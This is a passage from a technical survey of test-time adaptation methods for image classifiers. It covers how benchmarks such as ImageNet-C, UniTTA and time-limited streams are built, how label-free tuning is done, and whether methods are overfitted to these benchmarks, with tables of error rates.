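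*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports more favorable results for choosing settings by source accuracy. It found that accuracy on ordinary and shifted images rises and falls together across settings, so the setting that does best on ordinary images is nearly the best on ImageNet-C. In the table above, choosing by source accuracy loses between 0 and 7.1 points, which is not negligible, but it never selects a collapsed model. This method requires labeled source images, which some users of a pretrained model don't have.

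*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 12 label-free criteria for choosing hyperparameters on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. The model was reset after every batch, which prevents damage from building up, and the unadapted model was included among the candidates. Tent was easy to tune. Eight criteria came within 0.7 points of the 84.8% accuracy achieved by tuning with test labels, and all 12 beat the source model's 70.6%. SHOT reached a higher 86.2% with test labels, but 11 of the 12 criteria chose settings that left it below the source model, so Tent is the better method for someone without labels.

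The same procedure failed on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects shown as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. The source model was 57.0% accurate. Tuned with test labels, Tent reached 57.2% and SHOT 60.2%. For both methods, every choice made without labels scored below the source model, even though keeping the source model was one of the options. Tuning is therefore easy on CIFAR-10-C partly because of the benchmark itself, where replacing the normalization statistics already brings a large gain.

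### The four holdout corruptions

A researcher can tune a method without using the 15 test corruptions by trying various settings on the benchmark's four holdout corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate) and fixing the best one before running the main test.

*Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* tunes all its method's settings solely on the holdout corruptions, and Press and colleagues used them to choose RDumb's reset interval. In *SITA*, Khurana and colleagues used them to set the weight of the stored training statistics, choosing 0.7 for CIFAR-10-C and 0.9 for ImageNet-C, but they note that holdout corruptions wouldn't be available in a realistic setting.

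The main objection to tuning on the holdout corruptions is that they resemble the test corruptions. Speckle noise resembles Gaussian and shot noise, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. The holdout images also come from the same photographs as the test images and usually have the same severity, stream length and label order. Tuning on them prevents a researcher from choosing the setting that scores best on the 15 test types, but the chosen setting may still suit only this kind of test.

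*SITA* contains a small example of the problem. Khurana and colleagues fixed the weight at 0.8 for image segmentation, which has no holdout corruptions. They found that 0.9 would have been better on one pair of datasets and 0.3 on another. A value tuned on the holdout corruptions would have been far from 0.3.

Tuning on four corruptions may also miss a failure on another. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* compared one pass of Tent over the ImageNet-C images with five. The extra passes raised accuracy on six of the 15 corruptions, including snow, fog and motion blur, but lowered it from 27.5% to 1.3% on the contrast corruption. Someone who had tuned on corruptions like snow and fog would have chosen five passes without noticing this drop.

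Although the holdout corruptions resemble the test corruptions, they are still a much better basis for tuning than the test labels. The resemblance also matters less for a learning rate than for an augmentation scheme, which can imitate a particular corruption directly.

### How much of Tent's gain comes from learning

Tent replaces the stored normalization statistics and also learns from its predictions. A comparison with the source model measures both effects together. In the original CIFAR-10-C results of Wang and colleagues, the error is 40.8% for the source model, 17.3% with batch-norm adaptation and 14.3% with Tent. The share of the gain that comes from new statistics alone is

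$$\frac{40.8-17.3}{40.8-14.3}=\frac{23.5}{26.5}\approx 89\%.$$

Entropy minimization contributes the other 3.0 points. Pseudo-labeling, an alternative that trains the model on its own confident predictions as if they were true labels, achieves about half of that gain, with an error of 15.7%.

The split varies between benchmarks, as these error rates show:

| Experiment | Source | Batch-norm adaptation | Tent | Share from new statistics |
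|--|--|--|--|--|
| CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10-C, Zhao and colleagues | 44.3 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 74% |
| ImageNet-C, Zhao and colleagues | 82.4 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 49% |
| ImageNet-C, Alfarra and colleagues | 82.0 | 68.5 | 57.3 | 55% |

Learning matters much more on ImageNet-C, where the stream is longer and Tent benefits from more updates. The CIFAR figures probably overstate what learning adds in normal use, because Wang and colleagues ran Tent offline, with a second pass over the images, and Zhao and colleagues tuned it with test labels.

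The two parts interact, so the percentages describe what learning adds after the statistics are updated. When Wang and colleagues kept the old statistics and learned only the scales and shifts, the error rose and was sometimes no lower than with batch-norm adaptation.

The right baseline depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to adapt at all needs a comparison with the source model, which Tent beats by 26.5 points. Showing that entropy minimization works requires comparing Tent with batch-norm adaptation, which it beats by 3.0 points. A claim that a new method improves on Tent requires testing both with the same network, the same stream and equally careful tuning. If a paper reports only the gain over the source model, most of that gain may come from new batch-norm statistics, which require no learning and almost no tuning.

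### A stream that doesn't wait

In the usual protocol, the next batch arrives only when the method has finished with the last one, so a method can take a hundred times as long as another without lowering its score. This is reasonable for sorting an archive of photographs overnight, but not for a traffic camera, which keeps recording while the model adapts.

Alfarra and colleagues proposed a stream with a constant speed, equal by default to the speed of the unadapted model. If the stream delivers $r$ images per second and method $g$ processes $R(g)$, its relative cost is

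$$C(g)=\left\lceil \frac{r}{R(g)}\right\rceil .$$

While a method with $C=3$ adapts to one batch, the latest version of the model classifies the next two without adapting to them. Every image still gets a prediction, but a slow method adapts to fewer images. The measured $C$ was 1 for batch-norm adaptation, 3 for Tent, 54 for MEMO and 810 for DDA, the diffusion method. Tent therefore adapts to about 261 of the 782 batches in an ImageNet-C condition, and DDA adapts only to the first.

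The table gives the error rates at severity 5 with a ResNet-50, using each method's recommended settings.

| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed |
|--|--|--|
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| DDA | 64.4 | 82.0 |
| MEMO | 76.3 | 81.9 |

SAR drops from second place to fourth, behind SHOT and Tent. EATA stays first, partly because it needs only the predictions to decide which images to skip, while SAR needs gradients. SHOT improves slightly when it learns from fewer batches, which suggests that it normally adapts too much. In the experiments of Cygert and colleagues, MEMO was the easiest method to tune but took 38 to 47 times as long as Tent. It loses almost all of its gain when images arrive at a constant speed.

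The default speed is strict because it leaves no time for adaptation. SAR regains its usual lead over Tent when the stream runs at an eighth of the default speed or less, but Tent is still better at a quarter or more. Time limits can also undo progress on other problems, such as correlated labels. On a CIFAR-10-C stream with that problem, RoTTA's error rose from 26.5% to 49.0% when the stream ran at constant speed, above the source model's 43.5%.

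Tuning recovers some of the loss. Raising Tent's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0004 reduced its error at constant speed from 60.8% to 55.9% on the four corruptions mentioned earlier, presumably because larger steps make up for fewer updates. But at every learning rate, the error was about 4 points higher than when the stream waited for Tent.

### Deadlines, impatient users and fixed budgets

In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) criticize this protocol for assuming that a spare copy of the model classifies the skipped batches without taking any computing time. They also object to the rounding in $C(g)$. If a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds, a method that needs 101 milliseconds per batch misses half of them, the same as one that needs 200. They instead measure time in milliseconds and score methods under three kinds of limit.

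**Deadlines.** Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and one model must handle them all. A batch that it misses counts as wrong, so the score is

$$U=\alpha\,\bar a,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of batches that the model processes and $\bar a$ its accuracy on them. When batches arrive as fast as the unadapted model can classify them, ETA processes 41.0% of them with an accuracy of 45.6% and scores 18.7%. Batch-norm adaptation is less accurate, at 31.7%, but processes 97.2% and scores 30.8%. To match it, ETA would need an accuracy of 75.1% on the batches it does process.

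**Impatient users.** Every batch gets an answer, but late answers are worth less. The accuracy on each batch is multiplied by

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+d/(T-\lambda)},$$

where $d$ is the delay, $\lambda$ the unadapted model's time of 39.9 milliseconds, and $T$ the response time at which an answer loses half its value. If $T$ is 50 milliseconds, Tent's delay of about 57 milliseconds gives a $\kappa$ of 0.15, so its accuracy of 42.9% counts as only 6.5%. Nearly all of this delay comes from the update after the previous batch. Tent's own prediction takes about a millisecond longer than the source model's.

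**Fixed budgets.** The method may use a certain amount of extra computing time in total, after which the model stops adapting.

Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 under 16 time limits, which makes 240 comparisons. Without a time limit, a recent method called CMF was the most accurate on 10 of the corruptions, and another, DeYO, on the other five. With time limits, CMF came first in only 29 of the 240 comparisons and did worse than the source model in 79. ETA, which never came first without a limit, came first in 103.

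The usual ranking predicts the ranking under deadlines better when there is more time between batches. When batches arrived as fast as the unadapted model could process them, the average rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.19. It rose to 0.97 when the intervals were four times as long. The usual protocol is therefore a good guide for a system with plenty of spare computing time, but not for one near its limit.

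The two studies disagree about Tent under the strictest conditions because they treat missed batches differently. If those batches receive predictions whose computing time isn't counted, Tent's accuracy is 38.4%, well above the source model's 18.0%. If they count as wrong, it is 16.6%, slightly below the source model's 18.2%. Neither treatment quite matches what a sensible operator would do. Since Tent updates after it predicts, a single model could classify every batch and update only when there is time. At worst, this model would perform about as well as batch-norm adaptation.

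Some of the failures with fixed budgets also look avoidable. With one second of extra time, most of the learning methods used it up within about 20 batches, and their accuracy then fell to 0.1%. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalization statistics accumulated from too few batches before the model stopped adapting. An operator could restore the source model at that point, or keep using the statistics of each new batch, which adds only about a millisecond.

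*Tempora*'s main results come from one random seed, default settings and one graphics card. When Sreeram and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-power computer, different methods performed best. A ranking under time limits therefore applies only to the hardware that produced it.

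## Building a test that varies the conventions

A test that changes one convention at a time can miss failures that appear only when two change together. On CIFAR-100-C, for example, RoTTA's error is 39.0% when only the labels are correlated, well below the source model's 46.6%. When only the corruptions are mixed, its error is 46.5%, about the same as the source model's. With both changes, its error rises to 53.8%, about 7 points worse than the source model's. RoTTA's class-balanced memory protects it from long runs of a single class but still pools images with different corruptions.

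*UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured these errors with a benchmark that controls the order of corruptions and the order of classes separately. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes test streams by two similar properties, the shift in the data and the correlation between neighboring images.

### How UniTTA builds a stream

UniTTA builds the stream one image at a time using two Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. One chain picks the corruption and the other picks the class. For each state $i$, the designer sets the probability $\alpha_i$ that the next image has the same state. Otherwise, the chain moves to one of the other states with equal probability.

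Take a stream with only two corruptions, fog and noise, and the transition matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row means that a foggy image is followed by another foggy one with a probability of 90% and by a noisy one with a probability of 10%. A run of fog lasts exactly $k$ images if the chain stays $k-1$ times and then leaves, so the average run length is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,\alpha^{k-1}(1-\alpha)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

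This gives an average run of 10 images for fog and 5 for noise. Since the runs alternate, fog makes up two thirds of the stream. If both staying probabilities were 0.5, each image would be equally likely to be fog or noise, regardless of the previous image, and the average run would last 2 images.

With $n$ states, the order is independent at $\alpha=1/n$ and correlated at values between $1/n$ and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the order is "continual", and the chain stays in one state until the designer moves it on. Each of these three orders can have balanced or imbalanced totals, so there are six settings for corruption and six for class, or 36 combinations. Du and colleagues left out continual classes, which they considered rare in practice, and ran the other 24 combinations.

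By default, the staying probability is 0.85 for corruptions and 0.95 for classes, so runs average about 7 and 20 images. A CIFAR batch of 64 then contains about ten runs of corruptions and four of classes. For a method that uses batch statistics, such "correlated" corruptions are almost the same as mixed ones. With shuffled labels, batch-norm adaptation has an error of 32.1% on CIFAR-10-C when corruptions are correlated and 34.2% when they are independent, against 21.0% when each corruption arrives in one block. The run length relative to the batch size is therefore more informative than the name of the setting.

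Imbalance also shortens the class runs. In the imbalanced version, the most common CIFAR-10 class is ten times as frequent as the rarest, and the staying probabilities range from 0.95 down to 0.50, so the average run shrinks from 20 images to about 8. This probably explains why imbalance raises batch-norm adaptation's error from 21.0% to 26.2% when labels are shuffled but lowers it from 49.4% to 41.5% when they are correlated.

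Readers also need to check what $\alpha$ means in a given paper. A higher value means more correlation in UniTTA and in the "sticky" streams of *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), but less correlation in the Dirichlet streams that Huang and colleagues use.

### Which combinations hurt most

The table gives UniTTA's error rates on CIFAR-10-C for balanced classes at severity 5. TRIBE keeps separate normalization statistics for each predicted class and averages them.

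| Method | Standard continual | Mixed corruptions | Correlated labels | Both |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.5 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 21.0 | 34.2 | 49.4 | 57.0 |
| Tent | 24.0 | 59.4 | 70.3 | 83.2 |
| ROID | 16.9 | 31.0 | 43.8 | 56.9 |
| NOTE | 22.6 | 24.5 | 31.8 | 38.5 |
| RoTTA | 17.8 | 33.5 | 19.5 | 36.9 |
| TRIBE | 18.2 | 31.9 | 18.5 | 32.4 |
| LAME | 45.1 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 40.5 |
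| UniTTA's own method | 28.4 | 31.3 | 16.4 | 18.5 |

The combination in the last column is the worst of all 24 settings for batch-norm adaptation, Tent, CoTTA, ROID, NOTE and RoTTA. The separate effects don't reliably predict the combined effect. NOTE's error rises by 1.9 points with mixed corruptions and 9.2 with correlated labels, but by 16.0 with both. For batch-norm adaptation, error rises by 36.0 points with both, less than the 41.6-point sum of the separate increases.

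Averaged over the 12 settings in the main tables, LAME is the only earlier method that beats the source model on all three benchmarks, although it does slightly worse than the source model on the standard streams. Du and colleagues' method has the lowest average error on all three. It keeps separate statistics for each corruption it detects and averages an image's features with those of the previous image when this makes the prediction more confident. The previous image has the same class 95% of the time in the balanced correlated streams, so the benchmark suits the method. On the standard streams, the method has a higher error than plain batch-norm adaptation on all three datasets.

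*BP-TTA* (2026) and UniTTA report different patterns for LAME on streams with changing corruptions and correlated labels. In *BP-TTA*, LAME does well on CIFAR-10-C but much worse on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. In UniTTA's version of the setting, LAME improves on the source model by only 2.4 points on CIFAR-10-C, but by 12.6 points on CIFAR-100-C and 7.4 on ImageNet-C. Batch size or class order may explain the difference, so a paper should state both.

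An average over many settings also depends on which settings it includes. Ten of the 12 settings in the main tables have correlated labels, and across those 12, batch-norm adaptation's average error on CIFAR-10-C is 47.0%, worse than the source model's 42.0%. Over all 24 settings, it is 39.8%, better than the source model's 41.4%.

UniTTA fixes the severity, uses one source model per dataset and keeps each method's published settings. Some of these choices also interact with label order. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) varied how fast a teacher-student method learns on an ImageNet-C stream where 50 classes supply 84% of the images for each corruption. The error was 47.5% at low speed and 48.3% at medium speed, but 86.8% at high speed, where two of three runs collapsed. Their remedy, SCALAR, evens out the class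 frequencies in the recent predictions that the student learns from. It cut the error at high speed to 48.1% but raised it at low speed to 49.1%.

### Broader mixtures and small devices

Fan and colleagues widen the mixture of images with their potpourri benchmark, which combines ImageNet-C at severity 5 with 30,000 artistic renditions, 50,889 sketches and 7,500 natural photographs that good classifiers get wrong. Potpourri+ adds the 50,000 clean validation images to check whether a model loses accuracy on ordinary photographs while it adapts to damaged ones.

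With a ViT, MoETTA raises accuracy from 54.2% to 65.1% on potpourri and from 55.9% to 66.2% on potpourri+. Tent reaches 61.0% and 62.3%, respectively. But ImageNet-C still supplies 89% of the images in potpourri, and clean photographs make up less than 6% of potpourri+. A method that lost 10 points of accuracy on clean photographs would score only about 0.6 points lower overall on potpourri+, so these benchmarks need separate scores for each part.

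MoETTA's lead over the next-best method, MGTTA, grows from 1.0 point on mixed ImageNet-C to 2.1 on potpourri. Tuning may have contributed, because Fan and colleagues searched for the rival methods' learning rates on the mixed ImageNet-C stream itself but gave MoETTA different settings for the potpourri benchmarks. Results can also be erratic. With a larger ViT, another method, BECoTTA, is 66.2% accurate on mixed ImageNet-C, 1.5% on potpourri and 66.0% on potpourri+. Clean images are unlikely to explain the recovery on potpourri+, so a collapse like this should be checked with repeated runs.

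In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) designed tests for phones and other small devices. They assume that a device adapts its model occasionally, on a small stored set of images, then freezes it to classify new ones. Most of their tests use CIFAR-10-C and a small ResNet-26, whose accuracy on severe Gaussian noise is 26.9% without adaptation.

- **Few images.** SHOT, the best method, multiplies the source accuracy by 1.74 with 256 images and by 2.74 with 8,192. Tent and SAR bring no improvement with 512 images or fewer.
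- **Few classes.** After adapting to images from only two classes, SHOT reaches 57.4% on all ten. The number of images grows with the number of classes in this test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of missing classes.
- **Mixed corruptions.** No method improves significantly on the source model, and SHOT often does worse.
- **Overlapping corruptions.** SHOT's accuracy falls from 79.9% with one corruption per image to 39.1% with three. This alone doesn't show that adaptation has stopped helping, because three severe corruptions also make the images much harder for the source model.

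Freezing the model after adaptation shows whether it works on images it didn't adapt to. After adapting to 128 images, SHOT scores 45.3% on those images but 37.1% on the full test set. Freezing also prevents Tent from normalizing with the current batch, which normally supplies most of its gain on CIFAR-10-C. Without a row for batch-norm adaptation, readers cannot tell how much of Tent's poor result comes from losing that normalization.

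UniTTA is the most useful of the three designs for finding out why a method fails, because it changes the order of the images and little else. Potpourri is closer to the conditions on a server that receives all kinds of pictures, and BoTTA to those on a device that lacks the resources to adapt often.

### The cost of a large grid

The computing time for a full grid grows quickly. Testing one method on 24 kinds of stream, at five severities, with three source models and three random seeds, takes 1,080 runs. With 75,000 images per run, Tent would need about 51 hours and MEMO almost three years at the speeds that Niu and colleagues measured on ImageNet-C.

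To save computing time, Guha Majumdar and Saha compared batch sizes on only six of the 15 corruptions, and they caution that the result may not hold for the rest. A better way to save time is to keep all 15 corruptions and run four streams: the standard one, one for each of the two most relevant changes, and one with both changes. With two severities, one source model and three seeds, this takes 24 runs, or a little over an hour for Tent. MEMO would still need more than three weeks.

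A large grid also gives authors more results to choose from. With 24 settings, many methods will look best in at least one, so authors should name their main settings before they see the results.

New tests can become conventions too. Fan and colleagues call mixed ImageNet-C the "de facto" standard for mixed shifts, only a few years after Niu and colleagues proposed it. Maharana and colleagues note that few methods have results on streams where corruptions return at irregular intervals, and that those results are generally worse. If every paper used UniTTA's staying probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95, researchers would soon design methods for runs of 7 and 20 images. Publishing the program that generates the streams, and drawing new run lengths for the final test, would make it harder to tailor methods to particular lengths. Papers should still report results on the standard stream so that readers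 can compare them with older ones.

### A procedure for designing or reviewing a test

1. Fix the intended use. Write down where the images come from, how many the system can collect before it must answer, how often the corruption changes and how long the system runs between restarts. A paper has probably skipped this step if it talks about self-driving cars but its tables cover only shuffled photographs in large batches.

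2. Choose streams to match that use. State the average run length for corruptions and classes next to the batch size, and include at least one stream that combines two difficulties. If images won't wait, add a time limit like those of Sreeram and colleagues. Separate tables for label shift, single images and mixed corruptions, with none for a combination, are a sign of a gap. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) and *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* both treat such conditions as separate scenarios.

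3. Declare the tuning data before the main run, and give every method the same number of attempts. Readers should be suspicious if the new method's settings change from one column to the next while its rivals' settings stay the same, or if a paper lists final settings without saying how it chose them.

4. Run the source model and batch-norm adaptation on the same streams as the new method. For a network without batch normalization, a simple learning method such as Tent can replace the latter. A missing row is easy to spot, but copied numbers are not. On the balanced ImageNet-C stream, Amar and Lindenbaum list an error of 36.1% for their method and 51.0% for Tent, but they took the rivals' numbers from runs that can differ in initialization and batch size. Their own method without the new component has an error of 38.1%, so the component itself contributes 2 points.

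5. Report results by condition. Besides the average, give the rate of harm, the largest loss and the spread between runs. A table with only a mean column leaves all of this out.

6. Test a longer stream, without outside resets, that lasts about as long as the system would run in practice. If that is too expensive, state the length tested and plot accuracy over time, so that readers can see whether it was still falling at the end. The usual signs that a paper skipped this step are a table that doesn't state the number of images or updates, and a stream in which each corruption appears only once.

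## Whether methods have been overfitted to the benchmarks

The charge that adaptation methods are overfitted to ImageNet-C and CIFAR-C can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Gains may shrink on other data. To show this, researchers have to run the same methods on corrupted images and on images that differ from the training set in some other way, with similar headroom.
- The order of methods may change, so that the winner on ImageNet-C is a poor choice elsewhere. This takes scores for several methods on both benchmarks.
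- Years of work on the same test sets may have produced false progress. The test here is whether newer methods keep their lead over older ones on fresh images of the same kind.

The first can be true without the third, because a method that only corrects noise may work just as well on noisy photographs that nobody has used before.

### Gains on other kinds of data

TTAB, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, covers three datasets without artificial corruptions. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes. In Office-Home and PACS, the test images differ in style from the training images, for example sketches instead of photographs. The table gives error rates. All methods carry their state from batch to batch except MEMO, which resets for each batch. T3A adjusts only the final classifier, using the average features of the test images it assigns to each class.

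| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | Office-Home | PACS |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Source model | 44.3 | 12.8 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 27.5 | 19.0 | 39.6 | 27.6 |
| Tent | 21.7 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 22.7 |
| SAR | 21.9 | 18.0 | 37.9 | 22.7 |
| SHOT | 21.0 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 17.8 |
| NOTE | 24.0 | 12.7 | 37.9 | 27.7 |
| T3A | 40.3 | 12.5 | 35.7 | 31.0 |
| MEMO | 38.1 | 10.8 | 37.6 | 39.4 |

Batch-norm adaptation removes 38% of the source model's errors on CIFAR-10-C and 30% on PACS. It removes none on Office-Home and adds 6.2 points of error on CIFAR-10.1.

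The low source error of 12.8% partly explains the CIFAR-10.1 result, because it leaves little room for improvement. Re-estimating the normalization statistics also introduces some error of its own, as it does on mildly corrupted images. The three methods that normalize with the current batch all have errors of about 18% or 19%, whereas the other four range from 10.8% to 14.8%.

Headroom can't explain the difference between Office-Home and PACS, because the source model makes almost as many mistakes on Office-Home as on PACS. The difference must come from the kind of shift, the networks or the number of classes. The sketches and cartoons in PACS lack much of the color and texture of photographs, so its shifts may change the feature statistics more than those in Office-Home do.

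As in TTAB's other tests, the use of test labels favors the methods that learn. Averages can also mislead. Batch-norm adaptation lowers the average error across the four datasets by 5.5 points but helps on only two. Zhao and colleagues write that every method except MEMO with carried state improves this average, but in their table, CoTTA with carried state raises the average error from 34.0% to 41.6%.

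A second benchmark shows the same contrast. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods on the three corruption benchmarks, Office-Home and DomainNet126, which has 126 classes of objects in four styles. Batch-norm adaptation raised accuracy by 22.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, 10.3 on CIFAR-100-C and 13.5 on ImageNet-C. On DomainNet126 it raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, but results for the 12 pairs of styles ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 8.7. On Office-Home it lowered accuracy by half a point. Yu and colleagues suggest that these shifts in style barely change the means and variances that the method corrects.

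With CLIP, some methods do better on corruptions than on other kinds of data, and others do worse. Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on corruptions, on natural shifts (new photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and difficult pictures) and on fine-grained datasets, with categories such as aircraft models or flowers. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the methods.

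| Method | Main change to the model | Corruptions | Natural shifts | Fine-grained |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| DeYO | Normalization layers | +9.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| SAR | Normalization layers | +6.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| BATCLIP | Normalization layers | +5.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| OnZeta | Class proportions and image prototypes | +3.9 | +2.7 | +5.6 |
| TPS | Text representation of each class | +1.9 | +5.8 | +1.4 |
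| TPT | Text prompt | +0.0 | +2.7 | +1.2 |

Methods that adapt normalization layers perform best on corruptions and have almost no effect elsewhere. TPT, which rewrites the text prompt, helps on natural shifts but not on corruptions. R-TPT, a variant designed to resist adversarial images, raises accuracy on natural shifts from 57.2% to 59.6% but lowers it on corruptions from 25.5% to 4.5%.

Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each shift changes. Noise and blur alter low-level image statistics, which normalization layers control, whereas a drawing of a dog differs from a photograph of one in more abstract ways.

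The first claim is therefore true of batch-norm adaptation and many methods built on it. These methods seem to fail on other shifts because they can correct only certain kinds of shift, so their failure doesn't show that anyone fitted them to particular test images.

### Whether the order of methods holds

Press and colleagues ran nine adaptation methods on the concatenated ImageNet-C stream, the three difficulty levels of CCC, and 3D Common Corruptions. 3D Common Corruptions has 12 corruption types that account for scene geometry, including the distances between objects. Like the ImageNet-C stream, it presents the types one after another without resets, and the scores are averages over ten orders.

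| Method | ImageNet-C, accuracy | 3D, accuracy | ImageNet-C, gain | 3D, gain | Share of gain kept |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Source model | 18.0 | 31.5 | – | – | – |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 31.5 | 35.7 | 13.5 | 4.2 | 31% |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 37.6 | 16.0 | 6.1 | 38% |
| EATA | 41.8 | 43.6 | 23.8 | 12.1 | 51% |
| ETA | 43.8 | 42.7 | 25.8 | 11.2 | 43% |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 45.2 | 28.5 | 13.7 | 48% |
| Tent | 15.6 | 24.4 | −2.4 | −7.1 | – |

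The new corruptions are easier for the source model, but that alone probably doesn't explain the smaller gains. Severity 3 of ImageNet-C is easier than the new corruptions and severity 4 is harder, and at both levels Tent (with resets) removed at least as large a share of the errors as it did at severity 5. The gains may be smaller because a corruption that depends on distance affects the near and far parts of a picture differently, and batch-norm adaptation can't correct them separately.

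Although the gains shrink, the order hardly changes. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. If $d_i$ is the difference between a method's ranks on two benchmarks and $n$ is the number of methods,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Between ImageNet-C and 3D Common Corruptions, only ETA and EATA trade places, so the sum is 2 and $\rho=1-12/720\approx0.98$. Repeating the calculation for every pair of benchmarks gives these values:

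| | ImageNet-C | 3D Common Corruptions | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 3D Common Corruptions | 0.98 | – | – | – |
| CCC-Easy | 0.80 | 0.83 | – | – |
| CCC-Medium | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.83 | – |
| CCC-Hard | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Long streams change the ranking of methods much more than new corruption types do, even though the long streams in CCC are built from the original 15 types. This suggests that conclusions about which method is best depend more on the length and make-up of the stream than on the choice of corruptions.

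However, the comparison covers only nine methods, and one of them, ETA, causes much of the drop in correlation. ETA ranks second on ImageNet-C but eighth on CCC-Medium, where its accuracy collapses. Without ETA, the correlation between ImageNet-C and CCC-Medium rises from 0.55 to 0.86, and the correlation between ImageNet-C and CCC-Hard rises from 0.62 to 0.95. In the later rerun, ETA reached 19.0% on CCC-Medium, which would rank it fourth there and raise the correlation with ImageNet-C to 0.84. The ImageNet-C ranking is therefore a fair guide to performance on long streams for most of these methods, but ETA is a serious exception.

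Rank correlations also don't show whether adaptation helps. Tent ranks seventh on both ImageNet-C and CCC-Medium, but its accuracy falls from 15.6% to 1.4%. Six of the nine methods beat the source model on ImageNet-C, five on 3D Common Corruptions, four on CCC-Easy and only three on the other two CCC levels.

The ranking of methods can stay the same when the network changes. In tests on ImageNet-C by Yu and colleagues, the order was EATA, SAR, Tent, CoTTA and T3A with both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On the transformer, they let Tent update layer normalization instead of batch normalization, and accuracy rose from 31.6% to 51.1%. This is evidence against a conclusion that Maharana and colleagues drew from segmenting street scenes. They consider it a robust result that methods centered on batch normalization, including Tent, fail on transformers.

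The ranking of the methods changes far more when the kind of shift changes. T3A was the weakest of the five on all three corruption benchmarks, and on CIFAR-100-C it lowered accuracy from 53.6% to 37.7%. On Office-Home and DomainNet126 it was the best, although it led CoTTA by only 0.3 points on DomainNet126. Yu and colleagues note that the network for these two datasets had an extra layer that may have suited T3A, so the kind of shift may not be the only cause.

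Huang and colleagues single out nine methods to illustrate a contrast between normalization methods and others. Across these nine, the rank correlation between results on corruptions and results on natural shifts is −0.47. The value would probably be less negative for methods selected at random.

### Whether reuse has produced false progress

Every paper that tests on ImageNet-C uses the same 50,000 photographs, corruptions and public labels. Even if no researcher tunes on the labels directly, methods that score well are more likely to be published and built on. Over time, this selection could favor methods that suit these particular images by chance.

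A rough calculation limits how large the effect of chance can be. If $k$ variants of a method are equally good and someone publishes the one with the best score, the score exceeds the true accuracy by at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score. For an error rate of 15% on 10,000 images, $\sigma$ is 0.36 points, so picking the best of 100 variants adds up to 1.1 points. The real effect should be smaller, since the score averages 15 corruptions and similar variants make many of the same mistakes.

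Chance selection therefore can't explain why methods cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 43.5% to about 15%, but it could affect comparisons between them. In the survey by Maharana and colleagues, nine methods have errors between 14.7% and 16.2% on this benchmark.

Numbers copied from other papers may be a larger problem than chance. Maharana and colleagues took their results from the original papers and from earlier benchmarks. They list an error of 14.7% for RoTTA, but its error was 17.8% in the UniTTA experiments on the same kind of stream. That gap is twice the spread of the nine methods.

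Random seeds can matter even more in harder settings. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* reports five runs of DeYO on zoom blur at severity 5, with one image per batch and identical settings. Final entropy barely varied, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The paper's own method improves on earlier ones by 2 to 3 points with single-image batches. Averaging over 15 corruptions makes a gap this small easier to detect, but a comparison based on one seed could still rank the methods in the wrong order.

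Rerunning old and new methods under equal conditions avoids relying on copied numbers. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommended comparing against simple baselines, because these can match sophisticated methods when well tuned. Yu and colleagues used the same networks and batch size for methods from 2020 to 2023, and chose each method's settings with the same kind of search. The table gives accuracies at severity 5, with each method starting fresh on each corruption.

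| Method | Year | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Source model | – | 56.5 | 53.6 | 18.2 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 2020 | 79.0 | 63.9 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 2020 | 79.8 | 68.3 | 43.8 |
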